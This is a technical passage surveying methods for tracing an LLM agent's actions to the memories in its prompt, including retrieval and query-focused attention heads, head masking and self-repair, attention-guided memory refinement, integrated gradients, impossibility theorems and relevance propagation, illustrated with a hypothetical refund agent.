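The copy score works better for raw experiences than for condensed ones, because an agent in a simulated household often repeats a stored command almost word for word. Low attention from copying heads is weak evidence that the agent ignored a lesson from a condensed experience.

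### Heads that find what a question is about

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, make a similar objection to the copy score, which they say can miss heads that retrieve text for paraphrasing or reasoning. Their alternative measures how much attention flows from the question to a passage:

$$\mathrm{QR}_h(q,d) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t \in q}\sum_{j \in d} \alpha^{(h)}_{tj}$$

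Here $q$ is the question, $d$ is the passage, and $\alpha^{(h)}_{tj}$ is head $h$'s attention weight from token $t$ to token $j$. Zhang and colleagues select heads by averaging this score over examples whose relevant passages they already know. They needed only 70 examples from LongMemEval, a test of chat assistants' long-term memory.

The two methods choose mostly different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 heads were in the top 32 of both lists. Masking the 32 query-focused heads left the model nearly unable to find a hidden sentence. Masking the 32 copying heads did far less harm, even though Wu and colleagues' method uses that same test to select them.

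Zhang and colleagues also used attention to rank the messages in LongMemEval and measured recall, the percentage of relevant messages that ranked near the top.

| Heads used for the ranking | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| 16 copying heads | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| 16 query-focused heads | 85.6 | 83.2 |

A few well-chosen heads rank messages better than the average over all heads, but recall measures whether the heads attend to the right text, not whether that text influenced the answer. In the refund case, a good query-focused head should attend to memory C, which is relevant to the customer's question. An operator who relied on that head could conclude that C guided the agent when A and B did.

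Zhang and colleagues apply a correction that could make this worse. They score each passage again with the question replaced by "N/A" and subtract the result, which removes attention the passage gets regardless of the question. But if memory A encourages refunds in every conversation, some of the attention behind its influence may also be the same for every question, and the correction would subtract it.

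Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DYSCO*, show that a model can attend to the right text and still fail. They gave Qwen3-8B a list of connections between points and asked it to trace a route, which only requires looking up the next connection at each step. As the prompt grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. The query-focused heads still ranked the correct connection in the top 5% at most of the steps, but they gave it far less attention than in shorter prompts.

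The ranking therefore stayed accurate while the model stopped using the information reliably. Ye and colleagues suspected that the signal had become too diluted, so at each step they increased every head's attention to the tokens that the query-focused heads attended to most. Qwen3-8B's scores on two tests with long prompts improved by up to 25% in relative terms. This is evidence that attention to those tokens helps, which the ranking alone could not establish.

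### Fitting a weight to every head

The method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, called AT2, does not pick a set of heads. It gives every head a coefficient and fits the coefficients to the effects of real removals. The score of a source $s$, such as a memory, is

$$\mathrm{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, \bar\alpha_h(s)$$

where $\bar\alpha_h(s)$ is the total attention that head $h$ gives to the tokens of $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response, and $\theta_h$ is the head's coefficient.

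Suppose a model has two heads. One gives memories A, B and C weights of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and its coefficient is 4. The other gives them weights of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.60, but its coefficient is only 0.1 because its attention is a poor predictor of the effect of removing a memory. AT2 scores A at 0.60, B at 0.40 and C at 0.26. A plain average of the two heads' weights would put C far ahead, with 0.33 against 0.08 for A.

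Like ContextCite, AT2 learns from random removals. It removes a source by blocking all attention to it, so the rest of the text stays in place. ContextCite needs new removals for each prompt, but AT2 fits its coefficients once, over 2,000 prompts with 32 removals each. The coefficients are fitted so that the summed scores of the remaining sources correlate with the log-odds of the response. AT2 can then score the sources in a new prompt without removing any.

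The training takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a response takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights.

On summaries and question answering, AT2 was about as accurate as regressions that used many removals for every prompt, and it did better than both a plain average of attention weights and a gradient score. The average did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, but AT2 still worked, so that model's attention weights contained information about influence that averaging obscured. AT2's coefficients worked about as well when fitted on general instructions as when fitted on the task itself.

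Of the three methods, AT2 comes closest to measuring influence, because it learns from the effects of removing parts of the context instead of from copied tokens or relevance labels. But AT2 is fitted to maximize correlation within each prompt, so its scores can rank the memories in one prompt, but their sizes can't be compared between prompts. The scores are also additive, so AT2 can't represent the overlap between memories A and B any better than ContextCite can.

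*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar method to a model that reasons about images, using 1,152 heads as features. The method's training examples include only cases where the model's final answer was correct. But an operator usually wants to explain mistakes, and the heads that predict influence in successful runs may be less informative in failed ones.

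### Heads that change with the task and the step

All three methods produce a fixed list of heads or coefficients. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying test to each token separately and found that the set of copying heads changed often. In Llama-3.1-8B, 13 heads were copying at a typical step, but 238 different heads did so at some point.

They measured the overlap between the active heads and a fixed list of the top 20 by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B and ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across five models. With a fixed list of 100 heads, it fell to 0.12 in Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that the active heads remain "largely uncovered" even by longer lists.

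The numbers instead indicate that a fixed list of 100 contains nearly all the heads active at a typical step. The list and the active heads together include at least 100 heads, so an average similarity of 0.1236 requires an average of at least 12 shared heads, and only about 13 are active at a typical step. The similarity fell because the list grew, not because it missed more heads. By the same reasoning, the top 20 contain at least 7 of the 13. A short fixed list can miss active heads, but a list of about a tenth of the model's heads would miss few of those that copy.

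Lin and colleagues also masked the heads that were active at each step, which damaged the model's ability to find a hidden sentence much more than masking heads from the fixed list or at random. This result is partly due to the method, because they first ran the model to see which token it would write, then ran it again with exactly the heads that pointed at that token masked. In the comparison runs, they masked the average number of active heads, so when unusually many heads were active, fewer were masked in those runs.

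A more practical test used five heads to choose which parts of a text the model could see as it answered questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, 45.6% of answers were exact when the heads were predicted anew at each step, compared with 39.8% for fixed heads and 27.2% for random ones. On Llama-3.2-3B, fixed heads did better than predicted ones (42.8% against 38.4%), and on Qwen3-8B the two methods were almost equal.

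Which heads matter also depends on the task. *PeekKV* (2026), a study of saving memory by storing less information for unimportant heads, reports that retrieval heads matter most on tasks that consist mainly of recall, but that on other workloads, heads outside that group are also among the most important. An agent has to choose actions as well as recall facts, so an operator should select heads using examples of the agent's own decisions.

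Results also differ between models. *From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) trained models to prefer their normal answers over answers they wrote with retrieval heads masked. On tasks with prompts of 128,000 tokens, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 46.40 to 48.68, while the same training with random heads masked raised it to only 47.04. On Qwen3-8B, masking random heads gave a slightly better score at that length than masking retrieval heads (45.86 against 45.62). Models whose copy scores were concentrated in fewer heads gained more, and Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference to this. In a model like Qwen3-8B, a short list of heads may leave out much of the retrieval.

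Further training changes a model's list of retrieval heads less than switching to a different model family does. Wu and colleagues found that copy scores in a base model and its later versions correlated above 0.8, while scores in models from different families correlated below 0.1. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained small models from scratch and found that training on long texts preserved nearly all the retrieval heads already there. But a head's effect on the output can change even if its attention pattern doesn't, as Ren and Wang concluded about their instruct models.

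### What masking a head can show

Masking usually means setting a head's output to zero. Ma and Okazaki do this by zeroing the part of $W_O$ that belongs to the head. This removes everything the head would have copied from anywhere in the prompt, at every position. If the refund agent stops issuing refunds when a head is masked, the head may have been copying from memory A or from the customer's message. Blocking only the head's attention to memory A would distinguish these possibilities.

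Masking random heads is also a weak control. About half of a model's heads never copy anything, and some are nearly idle, so removing them unsurprisingly does little. A stricter control would mask other heads from the same layers as the selected heads, with outputs about as large.

Masking a head can understate its importance, because other parts of the model may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer, another layer made up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this effect for single heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of text. The model compensated for many of the heads, but only partly, so disabling them still changed the output slightly.

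Lin and colleagues observed compensation in retrieval itself. When they masked five or more of the active heads, heads that had not been copying began to copy, including, on average, 4.5 to 7 of the fixed top 20. This did not preserve accuracy, which fell from 1.0 to zero with 20 heads masked.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of the compensation seen after a head is removed was already active before the removal. Suppose a head raises the log-odds of the refund by 2.0, and a later component always offsets 40% of whatever the head adds, which is 0.8. Masking the head removes both effects, so the log-odds fall by only 1.2. The later component can look like a backup that switched on after the masking, when it has only stopped offsetting the head.

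To distinguish the two accounts, Ahmad and colleagues had four models judge whether statements were true or false. They first identified one or two neurons, single units in the feed-forward step, that carried just over half of each model's verdict. They then set the signal in these neurons to several strengths $\lambda$, where 1 is normal, 0 means no information about the verdict, and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later component $r$ followed a straight line:

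$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A straight line with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component opposes the signal in proportion to its strength, even when nothing has failed. A backup that switches on only after a failure would instead stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths between them reasonably well.

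Most of the evidence comes from neurons whose output relates to words such as "true" and "false", although Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in seven of the ten attention heads they tested in GPT-2 Small. The pattern doesn't obviously explain why new heads began to copy in Lin and colleagues' experiment, but it does change how to interpret a weak masking result. The drop of 1.2 is a correct measure of what happens to the refund without the head, but it is smaller than the amount the head was adding.

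A large drop in performance from masking a head is good evidence that the head contributes to the behavior under the tested conditions, as long as masking comparable heads causes a much smaller drop. A small drop doesn't show that the head was inactive. Neither result identifies which memory the head was reading.

### Attention-Guided Memory Refinement

Most of this research uses questions whose answers are in the prompt. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (Hong, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applied retrieval heads to agents that act on past experience. Its method, Attention-Guided Memory Refinement, uses attention to decide how to rewrite a memory after the agent has finished a task with it. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and worked in a simulated household (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (ScienceWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). The agent received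 one retrieved raw experience for each task.

To select heads, Hong and colleagues collected tasks that the agent failed without a memory and completed with one. A language model compared the two runs and identified the step that made the difference and the snippet of memory that supported it. Each head's score is its total attention to these snippets over all $N$ tasks:

$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{j \in \mathrm{snippet}_i} \alpha^{(h)}_{\mathrm{last},j}$$

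The score measures attention from the last token of the prompt before the decisive step. It uses the top five heads in each model, which were all in two middle layers. It counts a snippet whether or not the agent quotes it, which avoids the main weakness of the copy score. But it relies on a language model's reading of transcripts, and only on cases in which the memory helped. Different heads might be involved when a misleading memory leads to a mistake.

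Masking the top ten heads in Qwen and the top five in Llama removed most of the improvement that memory had brought in the household and the laboratory, while masking random heads had little effect. This is good evidence that the selected heads matter to these agents, but weaker evidence that they matter because they read the memory, since the comparison doesn't include masking the same heads when the prompt has no memory. If success fell just as far without memory, the heads would be doing something more general, such as reading the task.

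#### The matrix of segments and steps

Hong and colleagues split each memory into segments, one for each step of the earlier task. Before the agent writes step $t$, segment $\ell$ gets the score

$$C_{\ell,t} = \frac{n_t}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\ \sum_{j \in \bar{s}_\ell} \alpha^{(h)}_{\mathrm{last},j}$$

where $H$ is the set of selected heads and $\bar{s}_\ell$ is the segment without its observation, which can be very long. The factor $n_t$ is the length of the prompt, which grows with every step and would otherwise shrink the scores. These numbers form a matrix with a row for each segment and a column for each decision. If attention were uniform, a segment's score would equal its number of tokens, so longer segments start with an advantage.

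To test the matrix, they ranked the segments of each memory by their highest score at any step and removed either the top 20% or the bottom 20%. With Qwen, removing the top segments clearly lowered performance, while removing the bottom ones had little effect. On average, the heads attend more to the parts of a memory that the agent needs.

This result doesn't establish what caused any single action. One of the memories has 23 segments, so the test would remove four or five of them at once, and one segment could account for the entire drop in performance. The test also measures performance on the whole task, so removing a segment that the agent needs at step 12 could lower performance even if that segment had no part in a mistake at step 3. Finally, the test compares only the two ends of one ranking, so a simpler ranking, such as by length, might work as well.

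#### Four patterns

Hong and colleagues describe four patterns in the matrix, each with its own change to the memory.

| Pattern | Attention | Change to the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Attended but wrong | High on the relevant segment, but the agent makes a mistake | Correct or clarify the segment |
| Missed relevant memory | Low on the relevant segment, with no strong competitor | Make the segment more prominent |
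| Distracted by irrelevant memory | High on another segment | Strengthen the relevant segment and clarify when the other applies |
| Low-utilization redundancy | Low on a segment throughout a successful task | Shorten or delete the segment |

The "attended but wrong" pattern is the most important of these for anyone who uses attention as evidence. In one case, the agent had to heat a mug, and the relevant segment contained both the correct command and misleading wording about opening the microwave. The selected heads attended to that segment, but the agent tried to open the microwave, which was unnecessary. An operator who saw only the high attention could conclude that the memory had helped.

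Attention alone can't show why the agent went wrong. The matrix could look the same whether the segment's wording caused the mistake or the agent read the correct command and opened the microwave out of a habit from its training. After Hong and colleagues' method rewrote the segment, the selected heads still attended to it and the agent used the correct command, which favours the wording as the cause. However, the agent also took a different route in the new run and reached the decision at step 22 instead of step 3, so the wording was not the only difference between the runs.

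A small difference in attention can also change which pattern applies. In the instructions for the model that rewrites memories, a segment's attention is high if it is more than 1.5 times the average at that step and more than half the highest value in the matrix. In one printed example, the relevant segment scores 242.5 and another scores 208.4. The threshold is 203.9, so the second segment counts as a distraction. If its score had been 3% lower, the same rules would have indicated "attended but wrong".

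#### What the attention data added

Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites the memory in two passes. In the first pass, it reads the transcript of a failed task and the memory, finds the first serious mistake, and names the segment that should have prevented it. In the second pass, it receives this analysis and the attention scores for the mistaken step, chooses a pattern, and edits the memory. The agent then repeats the task, and the software keeps the edit only if the result improves enough. Hong and colleagues rewrote memories on training tasks and measured the results on separate test tasks. They also tested a version without the second pass, in which the model edits the memory directly in the first pass.

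| Agent and task | Original memory | Rewritten without the attention-guided pass | Rewritten with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, household | 70.90 | 77.61 | 81.34 |
| Qwen, laboratory | 67.69 | 67.98 | 77.20 |
| Qwen, shop | 51.04 | 57.76 | 63.86 |
| Llama, household | 26.12 | 37.31 | 47.76 |
| Llama, laboratory | 76.18 | 80.33 | 83.74 |
| Llama, shop | 41.45 | 54.90 | 63.26 |

The full method did best in all six cases. Some of the differences are small. For example, the scores of 77.61 and 81.34 match 104 and 109 successes out of 134 tasks, a difference of five. The improvement is larger in most of the other cases.

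The version without attention data also omits a model pass, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the attention data. The second pass has Gemini analyze the mistake again and adds new instructions, including one to insert an "IMPORTANT NOTE" that tells the agent what it must do. Either the extra analysis or the new instructions could improve a memory without any attention scores.

A better control would keep the second pass and its instructions but shuffle the attention scores among the segments. Hong and colleagues do not report such a test. The improvement would be due to the extra pass if shuffled scores worked as well as real ones, and to the scores if performance fell back to the level of the version without that pass.

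For Qwen in the household, Hong and colleagues found that their method's advantage over other memory systems was largest in cases of distraction, which gives the attention data some indirect support. Attention adds the most in these cases, where it identifies a second segment to change. In both "attended but wrong" and "missed relevant memory", the second pass edits the segment that the first pass has already named, so attention affects only the style of the edit. But the second pass itself had sorted the cases into patterns, and the other systems build their memories differently, so this result can't replace the missing control.

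## Gradient saliency

The attention scores that Hong and colleagues collected can locate the part of a memory that an agent read before a mistake, but they can't show whether reading it made the mistake more likely. Gradients come closer to showing this. A gradient measures how a chosen output, such as the probability of the refund command, would respond to a very small change in a token of the prompt. Unlike an attention weight, it covers the whole computation from token to output, and its sign shows whether the change would raise or lower the output. But the operator wants to know what the agent would have done without memory A, which a gradient doesn't directly measure because deleting a memory is not a small change.

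### From a small change to a missing token

Before the first layer, a model converts each token $j$ into a vector $e_j$, its embedding. Let $F$ be the output to explain, for example the log-probability of the refund. The gradient $g_j = \partial F/\partial e_j$ contains the rate at which $F$ changes with each entry of $e_j$. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to $e_j$ changes $F$ by about $g_j \cdot \delta$. One backward pass, which works from the output back to the prompt, computes the gradients for all tokens.

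Gradient times input extends this slope until the embedding reaches zero:

$$\mathrm{GI}_j = e_j \cdot g_j \approx F(x) - F(x \text{ with } e_j = 0)$$

This estimates how much $F$ would fall if the token's embedding were zero. The estimate is exact if $F$ is linear between the actual embedding and zero, but it can be badly wrong if $F$ levels off or bends.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

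Redundant memories are a case where $F$ levels off. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of the lessons in memories A and B, and let the agent's inclination to refund be $f = \min(1, a+b)$. With both memories in the prompt, $a = b = 1$, so $a+b = 2$. Because $f$ is flat when $a+b > 1$, a small change to either memory doesn't change $f$, and both the gradient and gradient times input are zero for each memory. Leave-one-out also gives zero for both, because removing either one leaves $f = \min(1, 1) = 1$.

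Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed integrated gradients for this problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, and add up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

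With a baseline of $a = b = 0$, both strengths rise together from 0 to 1. Each gradient is 1 during the first half of the path, where the sum is below 1, and 0 during the second half. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5 over the path, so A and B each score 0.5.

The two scores sum to 1, which is the whole difference between $f$ at the input and at the baseline. This property, called completeness, always holds:

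$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Software approximates the integral by summing over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is too far off.

Integrated gradients detects the redundancy only because the baseline removes A and B together. If the operator moves only A to the baseline, $f$ stays at 1 along the whole path and A scores zero. Completeness means that when only one memory changes, its score equals the effect of replacing that memory with the baseline. A plain replacement test measures the same effect in two runs.

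The division of credit also depends on the size of the inputs. If $b$ were 3 instead of 1, A would score 0.25 and B 0.75, although either memory would still be enough alone. Shapley values would give each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar disagreement for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where both inputs are necessary. With inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. They call the choice between the two somewhat subjective.

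They also argued that integrated gradients is the only attribution method with a particular set of desirable properties. Other researchers have since published counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) identifies sets of properties that only integrated gradients has. Neither argument shows that a memory's score predicts what the agent would do without that memory.

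### Attention times gradient

An attention weight leaves out the size and direction of what a head copies. Multiplying the weight by its own gradient puts both back:

$$\mathrm{AG}_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}$$

In the earlier example with a single head, memory A had a weight of 0.15 and a copied vector of length 2, with a cosine of 0.5 to the direction that favours a refund. Raising A's weight moves the head's output in that direction at a rate of 2 × 0.5 = 1. Multiplying this rate by the weight gives A a score of 0.15. Memory C had a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 6, so if its cosine is −0.5, it scores −0.15. The two weighted vectors have the same length, but their scores have opposite signs.

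In a full model, investigators usually keep only the positive products, average them over heads and combine the layers with a form of attention rollout. Discarding the negative products would hide the fact that C counted against the refund. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) uses a variant that follows Chefer and colleagues (2021) but includes only the heads it identifies as important.

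The formula treats each attention weight as if it could change alone, although softmax makes the weights sum to 1. Like raw attention, it also scores positions that may already hold information from other tokens. Gradients at the embeddings avoid the second problem because information from different tokens has not yet been mixed.

### Adding up tokens into memories

All these methods score tokens, or single entries of an embedding, so the operator has to combine the scores. The following token scores are invented:

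| Memory | Token scores | Sum | Average | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6, −0.5, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.3 |

A ranks first by sum, B by average and C by absolute values. The sum is the best choice for gradient times input and integrated gradients because it estimates the whole memory's effect and preserves completeness. As with attention, averaging favours short memories.

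Absolute values show how sensitive the output is to a memory in either direction. This can be useful because C may contain a phrase like "do not refund" whose words pull in opposite directions. But errors no longer cancel, so a raw experience of 400 tokens can reach a high score from noise alone. *TracLLM* (2025), a study of how to trace an output to parts of a long context, used a baseline that added up the absolute entries of each token's gradient, then summed over the tokens of each text. It reports that the gradients were very noisy and that the baseline performed poorly.

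### Sanity checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found another problem with absolute values. They tested whether an image classifier's saliency maps depend on what it has learned. In one test, they replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they compared the maps of a network trained on shuffled labels with those of a network trained on the real labels. If a method produces the same map in both cases, the map can't explain anything the network learned.

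Plain gradients changed a lot in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed when the weights were random. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the experimenters randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. The ranking by signed score lost almost all resemblance to the original as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input's structure remains visible when the signs are dropped.

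Text has a similar structure, because some tokens have longer embeddings than others. An operator can check whether this structure drives the scores by randomising the last few layers of the model and recomputing them. If the ranking of memories A, B and C stays the same, it reflects their wording more than the model's decision. If the ranking changes, this shows only that the scores depend on the model.

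The test results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the tests on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed. The earlier failure of guided backpropagation may therefore be due as much to the images as to the method.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Completeness can be a source of error. The functions $f(a) = a$ and $h(a) = 3a - 2a^2$ are both 0 at $a = 0$ and 1 at $a = 1$, so integrated gradients gives the input a score of 1 in both cases. At $a = 1$, however, $f$ is rising and $h$ is falling, so a positive score does not show that increasing the input would increase the output.

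Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalise this. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, where linear means that if the model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near an input. For any such rule,

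$$\mathrm{specificity} \le 1 - \mathrm{sensitivity}$$

where both are worst cases over all the models that fit each hypothesis. Flipping a coin achieves the same. The proof constructs two models with identical scores that behave differently near the input, which is possible because the scores also depend on a distant baseline. The plain gradient escapes the theorem and answers correctly for small enough changes.

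The theorem applies to rich classes of models, including neural networks, but training might never produce the models on which the methods fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but no text, with ten networks for each dataset. They tested whether attributions could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

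These questions concern small changes near the input, but the operator wants to know what removing a memory would do. Integrated gradients don't resolve this difficulty. At $a = b = 1$, with a baseline of zero, $\min(1, a+b)$ and $(a+b)/2$ both give A and B integrated gradients of 0.5, but removing A changes the first function by 0 and the second by 0.5. The operator therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether A was redundant.

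*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Its argument concerns sets of equally good models that rank the features differently, so it doesn't apply directly to two similar memories in one model's prompt. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scores for groups can succeed. For the refund agent, this suggests scoring A and B together.

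Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. In their example, it takes about 20,000 evaluations to find out whether any of ten pixels matters, because each pixel can take a continuous range of values. A memory is either in the prompt or not, so eight runs cover every combination of three memories.

### MIRAGE

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied gradients to retrieved documents. Their method, MIRAGE, adds citations to an answer that a model has already written. It works in two stages:

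1. For each token of the answer, it compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the documents, keeping the earlier part of the answer fixed. It selects the tokens where the difference is unusually large.
2. For each selected token $y$, it finds the token $y'$ that the model would have written without the documents. It then scores each document token $j$ by the length of a gradient, $\lVert \nabla_{e_j}(p(y) - p(y')) \rVert$, and cites the documents that contain the highest-scoring tokens.

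For the refund agent, the first stage would identify the tokens of the command that depend on the memories, and the second would look for what favours the refund tool over the tracking tool. But if a memory only raises the probability of a refund from 0.60 to 0.95, $y$ and $y'$ are the same token, so the difference in the formula is zero and every score is zero.

Qi and colleagues compared the citations with human judgments on questions in five languages. They kept the 1,144 test cases in which the model reproduced the answer that people had judged.

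| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Entailment model, original languages | 68.0% |
| Entailment model, after translation into English | 84.2% |
| MIRAGE, top three tokens | 79.0% |
| MIRAGE, top 5% of tokens | 83.4% |
| MIRAGE, top 5%, threshold tuned on human judgments | 86.7% |

The entailment model is a separate 11-billion-parameter model that decides whether a document supports a sentence. MIRAGE matches its performance without such a model. On longer answers by Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, MIRAGE's citations scored 45.6 on F1, compared with 30.6 for citations that Zephyr wrote itself. With Llama 2, MIRAGE's lead was much smaller, at 27.6 to 26.0. Both comparisons used the entailment model to judge the citations.

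These figures measure plausibility, because the people and the entailment model judged whether a document supports the answer, not whether the model had used it. In one of the printed examples, a retrieved document explains that entering a code on a keypad stops an alarm that has gone off by accident, but Zephyr wrote that entering the code prevents false alarms. MIRAGE cited nothing, and Qi and colleagues count this as correct because the document doesn't support the claim. But Zephyr may well have got the claim by misreading that document, in which case a faithful method should have cited it. Deleting the document and scoring the sentence again would test this. An operator looking for the cause of a mistake needs to find memories the agent misread as much as those it read correctly.

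### Tests on recent language models

Newer evaluations compare gradient scores with the effects of removing text. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 passages per task. They set the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The table summarises the fall over the three rates for the larger models, and a larger fall is better. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage.

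| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5-3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3-4B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3-4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| Gradient times input | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.17 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.81 | 1.20 |

All the gradient methods find tokens that matter far more than random ones. Integrated gradients takes 20 times as many gradient calculations as gradient times input, yet it was clearly worse on Llama and clearly better on only one of the tasks shown. Fisher Scope, one of the paper's own methods, measures how strongly a token can shift the whole distribution over next tokens. It usually did best, but an operator can't use it to determine whether a memory favoured the refund or the tracking tool, because it doesn't target a particular action and its scores have no sign.

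This test removes many tokens together, so it can't establish how much each one contributed. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* removed one scored item at a time. The median rank correlation between integrated gradients and the effect of removal was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Part of this reflects the size of the items, since size alone gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53. For each response, the comparison used the five highest-scoring items and five random ones, and a high correlation is easier to get with that mix than among five strong candidates. The items were learned adjustments to vectors in the middle of the network, so the figures are only indirect evidence about the text of a memory.

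Whether attention or gradients score better can depend on how the test removes words from the prompt. *ICE* (2026) compared the two methods first by deleting words and then by replacing them with retrieved text. When Llama 3.2 had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion. Under replacement, attention fell to 42.6% and gradients reached 83.4%. On short film reviews, attention did better under both procedures. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows that a method can also appear more faithful because its scores leave more of the text in the altered prompt, so a fair comparison removes the same amount of text for every method.

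Position affects gradients as well as attention. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025), attribution scores for next-word prediction peaked sharply at the beginning and end of the context. Llama-3.2-1B also showed an oscillating pattern under integrated gradients that disappeared under SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Swapping the positions of two memories is therefore a useful check for gradient scores too.

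### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation takes the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this down to the prompt. If unit $j$ adds $z_{jk}$ to unit $k$ in a linear layer, it receives

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_i z_{ik}}\,R_k$$

Suppose A, B and C contribute 0.6, 0.5 and −0.1 to a unit with a relevance of 1. They receive those same amounts of relevance. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, whereas gradients can shrink or explode with depth, as *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) notes.

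Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for image networks in 2015. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), transformers need additional rules for multiplying attention weights by values and for the normalisation steps that rescale each vector. Early versions for transformers skipped the feed-forward step. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues published AttnLRP, which provides rules for attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a version of LRP that multiplies the input by a gradient computed with altered rules, so it needs only one backward pass.

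*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies AttnLRP to language models' mistakes. It attributes the difference between the model's scores for two candidate tokens, which for the refund agent could be the names of the two tools. The paper uses AttnLRP for its faithfulness compared with other methods, though it does not strictly preserve the total.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. In the saturation example, if a network adds $a$ and $b$ and then caps the result at 1, the usual rule passes the relevance through the cap unchanged, and A and B get 0.5 each. The same function can also be written as $1 - \max(0,\, 1-a-b)$. At $a = b = 1$ the second term is zero, so the constant 1 receives all the relevance and A and B get none. The method can therefore give redundant memories credit or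 none, depending on how the network implements the overlap. Relevance scores can also diverge from removal results in trained transformers, as the title of *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) indicates.

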